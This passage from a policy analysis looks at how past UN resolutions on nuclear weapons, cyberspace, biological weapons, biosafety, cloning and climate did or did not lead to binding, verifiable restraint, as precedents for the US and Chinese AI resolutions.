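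The US, Britain and France voted against. The Soviet Union voted in favour, less than four weeks after exploding the largest bomb ever tested. Its vote is very weak evidence that it wanted a treaty of this kind, because Moscow could expect the Western powers to refuse one and so never had to show whether it would accept one itself.

The sponsors wanted a conference to sign a convention. In December 1962 the UN General Assembly (1962) asked the Secretary-General to consult governments further about holding one. A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Question of convening a conference for the purpose of signing a convention* (1963) passed by 64 votes to 18, with 25 abstentions. That was nine more votes in favour than in 1961, but the UN had also gained eight members, and the number of votes against had barely changed.

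In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether resolutions like 1653 had made the use of nuclear weapons illegal under customary law. It found that they had not, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. A treaty banning nuclear weapons, including their use, followed in 2017, almost fifty-six years after resolution 1653, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

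In the same session of the Assembly, Ethiopia and its partners asked the nuclear powers to give up the use of their main weapon, while Aiken asked them to stop other countries from getting it, which they already wanted to do. Aiken asked much less of the powers whose support he needed, and only his resolution led to inspections.

### The American-Russian cyber resolution

The closest parallel to the AI resolutions dates from 2018, when the US and Russia sponsored rival resolutions on state conduct in cyberspace. The Russian one set up a working group open to every UN member and passed by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. The American one set up a smaller group of experts and passed by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions. Many governments voted for both, much as about a hundred later co-sponsored both AI resolutions.

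Both groups agreed on reports by consensus in the spring of 2021, although two forums on one subject might have produced two sets of rules. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2021) submitted its report that May. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva in June and started bilateral talks on cybersecurity. That autumn, their diplomats jointly submitted a single draft resolution.

The title of the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2021) combines Russian and American wording. It begins with the name Russia had used for its texts since 1998, then adds the American phrase "advancing responsible State behaviour". More than a hundred other states joined Russia and the United States as sponsors, and the Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 76/19 on 6 December without a vote. The subtitle of *Cyber Security at UNGA's First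 Committee 2021* (2021), by ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that follows these talks, described the scene as "an appearance of harmony".

Each side could again claim the text as its own. Zinovieva and Zinchenko, of the Russian foreign ministry's university, wrote that it reflected Russia's priorities and principles Moscow had advocated since 1998. They also pointed to its emphasis on preventing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

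In most respects this was a stronger signal than the AI exchange of 2024. The two governments led one resolution together instead of adding their names late to each other's. It dealt with security, while the AI texts dealt mostly with development and left out military uses. It also rested on eleven voluntary norms that the Assembly had endorsed in 2015, including one that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in other countries. For a few weeks, the two governments also cooperated in practice. In January 2022 Russia's security service raided REvil, a ransomware gang that had attacked American companies, and said it had acted on information from the United States. This was cooperation at the third level, where governments actually exchange money or information.

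Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, eighty days after the Assembly adopted resolution 76/19. About an hour before the invasion, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat, cutting off users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Operators in Germany lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. The US and the European Union later blamed Russia for the attack. By April, Russian officials were saying that Washington had closed the bilateral cyber channel.

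The joint sponsorship of the cyber resolution was no guide to how Russia would later behave in cyberspace, the area the resolution covered. A cyber resolution could not fairly be expected to prevent a war, and Russia decided to invade Ukraine for reasons that had little to do with the UN's work on computers. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly disrupt US-Chinese cooperation on AI, even if both governments had been sincere beforehand.

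Rival drafts returned within the year. In the autumn of 2022, France led a proposal for a permanent programme of action, with American support, and Russia submitted its own text. Russia also wanted a legally binding convention. Most Western governments opposed one because they thought existing international law was enough and feared a new treaty would help states control information.

### What survived the war

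The UN working group kept meeting anyway, and on 11 July 2025 it adopted its final report by consensus. The report included an agreement to create a permanent UN forum on the subject. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls this a major outcome after four years of effort. The Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The new body, the Global Mechanism, replaces a series of temporary groups. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six rounds of expert talks since 2004 and two working groups. States will discuss threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building and help for poorer countries, with a full session every year and a review every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. The United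 Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* reports that the UN's disarmament chief welcomed a "permanent, single-track" process at the first substantive session, in July 2026. Bringing all states back into a single process was an achievement after the split of 2018.

Resolution 76/19 probably contributed only a little to the working group's survival. The Assembly had created the group a year earlier with a mandate running to 2025, so the group didn't need renewed goodwill between Washington and Moscow to continue. The consensus rule let each government block the text if it stayed, while leaving would have let the other side write it. Competition for influence can therefore keep a forum going even when neither side trusts the other.

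The evidence here supports the first-step view more than the invasion would suggest. Supporters of that view would expect a habit of contact to survive an unrelated dispute, and contact continued in New York. But the bilateral talks, where the two governments could have exchanged sensitive information, did not survive.

The Global Mechanism imposes no restraint that anyone can check. The norms are still voluntary, and no inspector or court decides whether a state has broken them. States also maintain a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. The directory makes it easier to share a warning, but nobody has to share one, so the mechanism is at the second level and perhaps slightly into the third.

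Even the second level has proved difficult. At the organisational session in March 2026, Russia complained that officials had used an unauthorised procedure to settle the choice of chair in advance, though it didn't oppose the candidate (Digital Watch, *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, 2026). The session ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would run the specialist groups, after Russia and Iran asked for changes (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*). In April, Global Partners Digital (2026), a London advocacy group, warned that the consensus rule could lead to paralysis.

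In July the Russian delegation was still pressing for legally binding agreements and improvements to the directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account. Such a demand doesn't prove that a government would accept restraint, because it may only want a treaty written on its own terms.

### Conditions that separate the cases

A resolution's sponsors are a poor guide to whether a treaty will follow. Washington and Moscow jointly sponsored resolutions 1722 and 76/19, but neither resolution led to limits on what the two countries could do. The Irish resolution, which neither country sponsored, preceded the treaty with the strongest inspections.

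Two conditions fit the outcomes better. In both successes, the superpowers privately settled their main dispute, which was over NATO's weapons in one case and inspection in the other. Restraint also suited both of them, and each gave up roughly as much as the other. Being able to observe cheating helped with the NPT and the partial test ban, but the space ban lasted without much monitoring, probably because neither side was much tempted to cheat. Limits on advanced AI would be harder, since both governments badly want the technology and software is easy to hide.

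This small, hand-picked sample has five episodes (counting the two space resolutions as one), four of them from 1961–63 and all of them between Washington and Moscow. With so few cases, patterns are easy to find by accident. If someone checks twenty yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss, the chance that at least one matches all five outcomes is about 47%. It is also easier to see that two governments' interests matched after they have signed a treaty than before.

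| | 1665 (1961) | 1884 and 1962 (1963) | 1722 (1961) | 1653 (1961) | 76/19 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Spread of nuclear weapons | Weapons in orbit, law of space | General disarmament | Use of nuclear weapons | State conduct in cyberspace |
| Sponsors | Ireland alone | Geneva committee members for 1884; outer space committee's draft for 1962 | US and Soviet Union | Ethiopia and other African and Asian states | US, Russia and over 100 others |
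| Vote | None, by acclamation | None | Unanimous | 55–20, 26 abstentions | None |
| What followed | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Outer Space Treaty | A negotiating committee, no disarmament treaty | A treaty without the nuclear powers | A permanent UN forum |
| Delay | 6 years 7 months | Just over 3 years | No treaty after 65 years | Almost 56 years | 3 years 7 months to the agreement |
| Level reached | 4, mainly for states without the bomb | Binding limit, but short of 4 | 2 | 1 among the nuclear powers | 2, with a little of 3 |
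| Disputed point settled privately? | Yes, in 1966 | Yes, in 1963 | No | No | No |
| Did restraint suit both powers? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Could each see the other cheat? | Largely | Poorly | Not without inspections that Moscow refused | Yes, but only after use | Often not |

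## The biosafety and biological weapons record

AI resembles biology more than it resembles nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and large plants that outsiders can often find, whereas the equipment for making a medicine can also produce germs for a weapon. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) explains that an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme. Universities and companies do much of the work in biology, and they have secrets to protect. Similarly, one AI model may help design both drugs and toxins, companies run most of the advanced systems, and outsiders can't easily see how they use them.

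The comparison between biological weapons and AI is weaker on motive. By the 1970s the American government saw little military use for biological weapons, and it could renounce them without giving up its drug industry. Governments would find it much harder to give up the AI they fear without also losing AI they want.

### A binding ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for Moscow to do the same. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical treaty drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva. That December the General Assembly commended the finished treaty in resolution 2826, by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining. The treaty had already been negotiated by then, so the vote is poor evidence that Assembly resolutions lead to treaties.

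The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the treaty. China joined in 1984, and the Convention had 189 parties by December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

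The treaty bans activities by their purpose. A state may hold a dangerous germ for a permitted use, such as vaccine research, in amounts that fit that use. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this the "general purpose criterion" and credits it with keeping the ban relevant to germs nobody has discovered yet. But it makes compliance depend partly on intent, which is hard to inspect. An AI treaty that banned dangerous uses rather than particular models would likewise stay relevant to new models, but compliance would also depend partly on intent.

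The Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the two governments that drafted the Convention, and it violated the treaty on a huge scale for most of the first two decades. In the 1970s it greatly expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which also did real medical work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

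The ban still has some value. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many had feared, and gives the Convention a major part of the credit. The Convention also gave Washington and London legal grounds for complaint when they confronted Moscow. But Nixon gave up the American weapons before there was a treaty, so the ban can't explain all of the restraint.

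### Annual reports that few officials read

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year about their high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and related matters. They later added biodefence programmes, past weapons work and vaccine plants. The parties called these confidence-building measures, which are not legally required, "politically binding". According to *BWC confidence-building measures*, the parties still disagree about whether that term means states must take part or are only encouraged to.

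Until 2021, no more than half of the parties reported in any year. The number then rose to a record 113 in 2024, about 60% of the parties. In 2025, 108 had reported by 12 September, and the Implementation Support Unit expected a new record.

The head of that unit gave more detail in an August 2025 briefing, included in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Thirty-five parties had never sent a report, down from 62 in 2020. About 65% of that year's reports were open only to other governments. Roughly sixty people answered a survey at a workshop for the officials who handle the treaty. Only 7% said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 29% said they never looked at them.

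Some reports seem to be missing because governments were unable, rather than unwilling, to submit them. Officials told the unit that they had too few staff, or no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. The unit has trained 1,888 people since 2022, and reporting has risen over that time. The training may not have caused the rise, but these problems are a reason to take the Chinese-led AI resolution's emphasis on capacity-building seriously, because a government without trained staff can't report on its AI systems either.

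The exchanges reach the third level of follow-through because governments hand over information that they could keep to themselves. But governments can also leave things out. The Soviet Union, for example, took part from the first round in 1987 and did not mention its weapons programme.

A nonbinding deal briefly achieved more. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed in a joint statement to allow visits to one another's nonmilitary biological sites. American and British experts visited Russian facilities, and in 1994 Russian experts visited sites in the West, including Pfizer plants. The visits stopped when the three governments couldn't agree on access to military sites.

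### The verification protocol and its long aftermath

From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a legally binding protocol to make compliance easier to verify. The protocol would have required states to declare the facilities most relevant to the Convention, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

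Both objections had some force. A determined government could hide a small weapons laboratory from occasional inspectors, and the inspectors might still learn a company's manufacturing methods. But Dando and Whitby (2025) write that the American administration was divided over whether verification was impossible, and that nobody seriously studied the alternatives. They add that some states that had seemed to delay the talks became keen advocates of verification afterwards. Once the United States had refused, these states could call for inspections with little risk of having to accept them.

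Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the parties decide by consensus. CBW Events (2025) argues that the talks could have continued under a different rule. The stalemate lasted until 2022, when the parties created a working group to strengthen the Convention. Verification was one of the group's seven topics.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the group's draft report, either formally or in informal talks. All of this agreement is provisional and the hardest points come last, so the percentage overstates their progress. On the first day of the August session, delegates reopened several paragraphs that they had already accepted informally. They do agree that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, so after four years of work, the likely result on verification is more talks.

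NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as one of the most contested subjects. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. The United States and China have much the same argument about AI chips.

The two governments also disagreed over the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines for scientists, which experts from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University in the US had worked on together. The American delegation proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them. China had already softened its wording from "endorse" to "acknowledge" and refused to weaken it further. If the two governments can't easily agree on a verb for voluntary guidelines that their own scientists helped to write, a verifiable limit looks far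 off.

The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He also said that the Convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

### The American proposal for AI-assisted verification

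On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the US government had ended the protocol talks. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an account by a long-time observer of the BWC meetings, says that Washington published no plan and sent the working group no paper on the idea. On 15 December American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva, advertised in their flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), as covering "implementation, verification, and assurance". The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, suggested using AI to help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic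 DNA. On verification, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and he didn't mention AI when he returned to the subject at the end.

Russia's praise also meant little. The General Assembly adopted its resolution on the Convention without a vote on 1 December, according to the report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025). Two weeks later, Russia blocked the agenda of that meeting, which ended after one day.

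The proposal contained a workable idea. The Georgetown Security Studies Review describes how AI could compare states' annual reports with public information in many languages and point out gaps, without a site visit. Following up on those gaps would be harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories work on weapons, and that the software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag four or five weapons laboratories and about 200 others. Someone would still have to visit them all, and the parties have never agreed to routine visits.

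Fluegel thought the speech was valuable mainly as a political opening, whatever its technical merits. That view was reasonable in December 2025, but the later negotiations only weakly support it. In February 2026 the American delegation wanted the future verification group to look only at the duties not to make biological weapons and to destroy existing ones, while many other delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the American delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding". The United States was at least discussing verification again, but it had started doing so in 2022, three years before the speech.

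### How a clause became the Cartagena Protocol

Biosafety offers a better precedent for the first-step view. A clause in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity required the parties only to consider whether they needed a protocol on safely moving and handling living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds. They decided in 1995 that they did. Talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, largely because the United States and five other crop exporters objected to the draft, but negotiators finished the text in Montreal the following January. The Cartagena Protocol came into force in 2003.

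An exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of a modified organism that will be released into the environment, for instance by planting. The importing country normally has 270 days to decide and may refuse even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain. Grain for food, animal feed or processing is exempt, which was an important concession to the exporters.

More than 170 parties, including China and the European Union, have joined the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. The countries with the most to lose from its rules mostly stayed out. The United States can't join because it signed but never ratified the biodiversity convention. Argentina and Canada signed the protocol without ratifying it, and Australia didn't sign.

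Companies from countries outside the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety still have to deal with it. An American firm that wants to sell modified seeds for planting in a member country must go through that country's approval process. It is debatable how much of this is due to the protocol, since governments could already regulate imports under their own laws. Its reach is also limited. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European restrictions on modified crops at the World Trade Organization, the panel decided in 2006 that it didn't have to take the protocol into account, because the complaining countries weren't parties.

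The 1992 clause required very little, but it gave a specific question to a body that met regularly, and importing countries wanted the answer to be yes. The two AI resolutions contain no equivalent. Countries that import AI could perhaps copy the protocol and refuse models untested for dangerous abilities, even without American or Chinese consent. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than one about seeds, because a downloaded model doesn't pass through customs.

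### The cloning declaration

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. Hardly any government defended the practice, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to cover research cloning too, in which scientists make cloned embryos to obtain stem cells. Britain, China, Belgium and others wanted each country to decide about research cloning for itself. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the whole question.

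The Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration as a compromise on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Supporters of a ban on research cloning could read this as one, while opponents could say that their research was compatible with both principles. The United States voted in favour and China against.

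The declaration seems to have changed nothing. Britain said it would continue to allow research cloning. The US government voted for the declaration, but Congress never passed a law against either kind of human cloning. No treaty has followed in more than twenty-one years.

Governments lost a treaty on a measure that nearly all of them wanted because some insisted on adding another that many did not want. AI talks could fail in the same way. Washington and Beijing might agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, for example, but still fail to reach a deal because one side attached human rights conditions or the other demanded an end to chip controls. The AI resolutions avoided a divisive vote partly by leaving such questions vague.

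### Legal form and real constraint

Legal status is a poor guide to how much these texts constrained anyone. The Soviet Union violated a binding treaty for years, while foreign experts gained access to laboratories under a nonbinding statement. Whether others could detect a breach or respond to it seems to have mattered more.

| | Legally binding? | Who could act on a breach or refusal? | What happened |
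|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | The Security Council, subject to vetoes | A vast secret Soviet programme |
| Annual data exchanges | No | Nobody | About 60% of parties report |
| US-British-Russian statement of 1992 | No | Each side could end its own cooperation | Visits to nonmilitary sites, then deadlock |
| Cartagena Protocol | Yes, for its parties | Importing countries can refuse a shipment | Exporters outside the protocol also need approval |
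| Cloning declaration | No | Nobody | Governments kept their own policies |

This explanation doesn't fit every case. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, although nobody could have checked whether it complied or punished it if it didn't. Britain and China both banned reproductive cloning at home without a treaty. Governments sometimes accept limits because they have little use for what they are giving up, and outsiders can easily mistake this restraint for the effect of an agreement.

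Making an agreement binding does seem to help it last. The Biological Weapons Convention survived the exposure of the Soviet programme, and its parties are still trying to repair it after more than fifty years. The visits under the 1992 statement went further than the convention but ended within about two years. Washington and Beijing could probably begin testing each other's AI models much sooner under an informal arrangement than under a treaty, but either could stop at the first serious dispute.

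## The climate record

Climate diplomacy is the fullest test of the first-step view. It began with a nonbinding Assembly resolution in 1988, and three treaties followed: the Framework Convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. As with AI, little can work without the United States and China, the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases.

### From Malta's draft to a treaty

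Malta's foreign minister raised climate change at the General Assembly after a warning from the law professor David Attard, according to Climate Home News. Malta first called the climate part of the "common heritage of mankind", a phrase that implies shared ownership in the law of the sea. Its revised draft, the UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), used the weaker phrase "common concern" and listed Malta as its only sponsor. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 6 December 1988 as resolution 43/53.

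Two UN agencies had just set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science. The UN General Assembly endorsed the panel in Malta's text and asked it for a review that would include elements for "a possible future international convention on climate". The 2024 AI resolutions contain no comparable request.

In July 1989 the leaders of the seven major industrial nations agreed that a climate convention was urgently required. The Assembly noted their agreement that December in a text reprinted in *General Assembly resolutions on Protection of global climate*. The 1988 resolution may therefore have given governments a convenient route to a convention they already wanted.

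In December 1990, again without a vote, the Assembly adopted resolution 45/212. Its first operative paragraph opens with "decides", a verb missing from the operative paragraphs of both AI texts. The resolution created a negotiating committee with a secretariat, a fund to help poorer countries attend, and a deadline of June 1992. The committee first met in Washington in February 1991 and finished the Framework Convention on 9 May 1992. By the end of the Rio Earth Summit that June, 154 states had signed it, according to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

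The Convention is binding but requires little. Under Article 4 of the United Nations (1992) treaty, all parties must publish inventories of their emissions. Developed countries must also adopt policies to limit emissions, and the richer ones must pay for poorer countries' reporting. Returning emissions to 1990 levels is only an "aim". The same article required the parties to review at their first meeting whether these commitments were adequate. At that meeting, in Berlin in 1995, they decided the commitments were too weak and began the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol.

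### From binding limits to pledges

Kyoto set numerical limits on emissions, with rules for reporting and compliance, but only for developed countries. The US Senate had unanimously opposed any such agreement a few months earlier. President Bill Clinton never submitted the protocol for ratification, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. In *Todd Stern* (2019), a Georgetown University podcast interview, the former US climate envoy says Kyoto ended up covering only about 25% of emissions.

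The Kyoto Protocol came closest to the fourth level of follow-through, limits that others can check. But the United States, then the largest emitter, stayed out, and China, which soon overtook it, had no limit to meet. Canada withdrew in 2011, and Japan, New Zealand and Russia declined to take on a second round of limits. According to Milkoreit's *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, the episode led other negotiators to doubt American promises for more than a decade.

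At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, President Barack Obama and the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China agreed on a twelve-paragraph deal in a closed meeting. Each country would choose its own target and let others review its progress. Many governments thought the deal unfair and ineffective, and resented the secrecy, so the conference did not adopt it. Governments adopted most of its substance a year later in Cancun.

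The Paris Agreement turned that design into a treaty. Every party must submit a pledge and report on it, but no party is legally obliged to meet its pledge. Milkoreit attributes this largely to American politics, since Obama could join without the Senate only if the agreement created no new legal obligations to cut emissions or provide money. The first-step view is right that a rejected nonbinding text became a treaty within six years. But the main commitment became weaker, because the treaty dropped the Kyoto Protocol's binding emissions limits.

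| | What was binding | Who was bound | What happened to emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 43/53 (1988) | Nothing | Nobody | No visible effect |
| Framework Convention (1992) | Reporting, policies and some funding, but no limit | All parties on reporting, developed countries on the rest | Developed countries as a group roughly returned to 1990 levels by 2000, mainly because ex-communist economies collapsed; US emissions rose by about 14% |
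| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Numerical limits | Developed countries that ratified | The group cut more than it had promised; the world total kept rising |
| Copenhagen Accord (2009) | Nothing | Nobody | The world total rose again after the recession |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Submitting pledges and reporting on them | All parties | Growth slowed, but the total still rose |

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. Emissions might have risen faster without the treaties, so the increase doesn't prove that they failed. Emissions growth has slowed since the Paris Agreement, but cheaper solar power and the pandemic account for some of the slowdown.

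### The announcement of November 2014

The US and China worked together outside the UN to prepare for the Paris climate agreement. Obama and Xi Jinping announced targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014, after secret talks that began in February 2013. China wavered during 2014 and suggested that a deal before Paris would come too soon, according to Climate Home News' *Stern discipline*.

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) was no more legally binding than the AI resolutions, and in it each country only "intends" to reach its targets. It was still much more informative, partly because the targets had numbers and dates, so anyone with the relevant statistics could check whether either government had met them. The United States would cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and about 20% of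 its energy would come from sources other than fossil fuels by then.

Domestic policy also supported each target. The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014) estimated that China would need 800–1,000 gigawatts of new low-carbon power, more than all its coal plants could generate at the time. The American target depended on the Clean Power Plan, a proposed power-station rule that faced lawsuits and strong opposition in Congress. ChinaFile's *The Domestic Politics of the U.S.-China Climate Change Announcement* argues that the US couldn't reach its target without that rule or a similar one, and that Xi faced resistance from state-owned coal, steel and power companies.

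Finally, the two leaders staked their own reputations on the climate deal. The Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014) reported that Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, attacked it as an "unrealistic plan". The political risk was probably smaller for Xi. Inside Energy & Environment's *The Road to Paris 2015* (2014) found that the announcement led the news in the US but received "starkly different emphasis" in China. Ambassadors, by contrast, handled the AI resolutions, which hardly anyone at home attacked.

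Both governments may have been announcing what they already planned. The White House expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 because of China's existing reforms, and described the American target as achievable under existing law. This makes the announcement better evidence of what the two governments intended, but weaker evidence that it changed their plans.

The US-China joint climate announcement of November 2014 changed the wider negotiations. Negotiators used some of its language at the UN conference in Lima a few weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress. Milkoreit explains its importance with the idea of a k-group, the smallest group of countries whose joint effort leaves each of them better off. Suppose there are two large emitters, and a cut by either one takes 3 points from the country making it but gives both countries 2. A country that cuts alone loses 1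 point overall, but if both cut, each gains 4 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. Here *k* is 2, so neither should act without the other. Each would still do better by letting the other cut alone, which is worth 2 points, so cooperation lasts only if both countries can detect and respond to cheating.

### What became of the promises

The cooperation deepened for two years. The two governments extended a joint clean energy research centre and promised equal funding for a carbon storage project in China, which would count as the third level of follow-through. Both joined the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, as the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) records.

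American climate policy then changed with the government. *US-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change*, a policy brief on the 2014 deal, had warned of this risk, citing Australia, where a new government had reversed climate policy. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, and Donald Trump's first administration repealed it. Trump also took the US out of the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2020, and Joe Biden took it back in on 19 February 2021, according to the 21st Century Chronicle.

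The bilateral talks were fragile too. Beijing suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed, and in November 2023 the two governments agreed that their next climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases. China's 2025 target did, even though Trump had by then begun a second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

American emissions in 2025 were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, short of the target. But by 2019 American power plants had cut their emissions by more than the 30% that the proposed Clean Power Plan sought by 2030. They did so without the rule, mostly because gas and renewables replaced coal. China got about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2025, and its carbon dioxide emissions seem to have levelled off in 2024. In both countries, economics probably mattered more than the announcement.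 China also still had the leader who made the promise and an industry that profited from keeping it.

### The forest treaty that never came

At Rio in 1992, governments opened the climate convention for signature and adopted the Forest Principles, which are not legally binding. The United States and other industrial countries had wanted a forest convention, but Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused because they saw it as an attempt to control their natural resources while rich countries kept burning fossil fuels.

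More than thirty-four years later, there is still no forest convention. Governments set up the UN Forum on Forests in 2000, agreed on another nonbinding text in 2007 and added a strategic plan in 2017. These results are at the first and second levels.

The Forest Principles had a loose review clause, in which governments promised to keep the text under assessment, while the climate convention set a date for its review and named a body that had to act on it. More importantly, the climate convention initially placed most of its demands on rich countries, which had agreed to negotiate it, whereas a forest convention would have restricted the countries that opposed it. An AI treaty that Washington or Beijing opposed would face the same problem.

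Deforestation has slowed since the 1990s without a forest treaty, while carbon emissions have risen despite three climate treaties. Many other things affect both trends, but signing a treaty is a poor measure of whether governments solve the problem.

### Two scientific panels

The AI panel that the General Assembly created in 2025 has quite a different design from the IPCC, though its supporters often compare the two.

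| | IPCC | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Who chooses the experts | Governments elect a bureau, which picks authors mostly from names that governments and observer organisations put forward | The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them |
| Do governments approve the summary? | Yes, line by line and by consensus | No |
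| Main reports | A full assessment every five to seven years, with special reports in between | Every year |
| Where the findings go | Negotiations under the climate treaties | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which does not negotiate binding rules |

Line-by-line approval is slow, and it lets governments weaken sentences they dislike. It also makes the findings harder to dismiss, because a government that has approved a sentence can't easily call it foreign propaganda at the next negotiation. The AI panel can publish faster, which matters in a field that changes every few months, but the United States and China can more easily ignore a summary they never approved.

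The more important difference is that the IPCC's findings went into treaty talks. In resolution 45/212, the General Assembly made the panel's first report, including its paper on legal measures, an input to the talks and told the head of their secretariat to work closely with the panel. Later reports informed the Kyoto and Paris negotiations. The AI panel has no treaty talks to inform, so even an excellent report on dangerous models would lead only to a discussion.

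### Leaving

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the Framework Convention and the IPCC, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). His second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the US gave formal notice, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). On 27 February 2026 the US gave notice that it was leaving the Convention, effective 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In December 2026 the US is therefore outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the Convention.

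The remaining legal duties have had little effect. The US missed the Convention's April 2025 deadline for its yearly emissions inventory and faced no penalty. It also sent no delegation to the annual climate conference in 2025 or 2026.

Leaving the Convention makes it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which is open only to parties to the Convention. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the Convention without a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that considers the exit unlawful, believes a president could, though one of its staff warned that a new vote would be nearly impossible to win. The Senate approved the Convention in 1992, but a president later left it without asking the Senate.

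The climate institutions have survived so far. The US is the only country to have announced that it will leave the Convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* reported that 197 nations would be represented at the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey (Gelles and Friedman, 2026). American lawmakers and governors went unofficially and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", according to *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026). The conference still ended without its central agreement, after Saudi Arabia and Russia refused to mention the move away from fossil fuels, according to the newsletter article *The UN Climate Summit Has Failed* (Fox, 2026).

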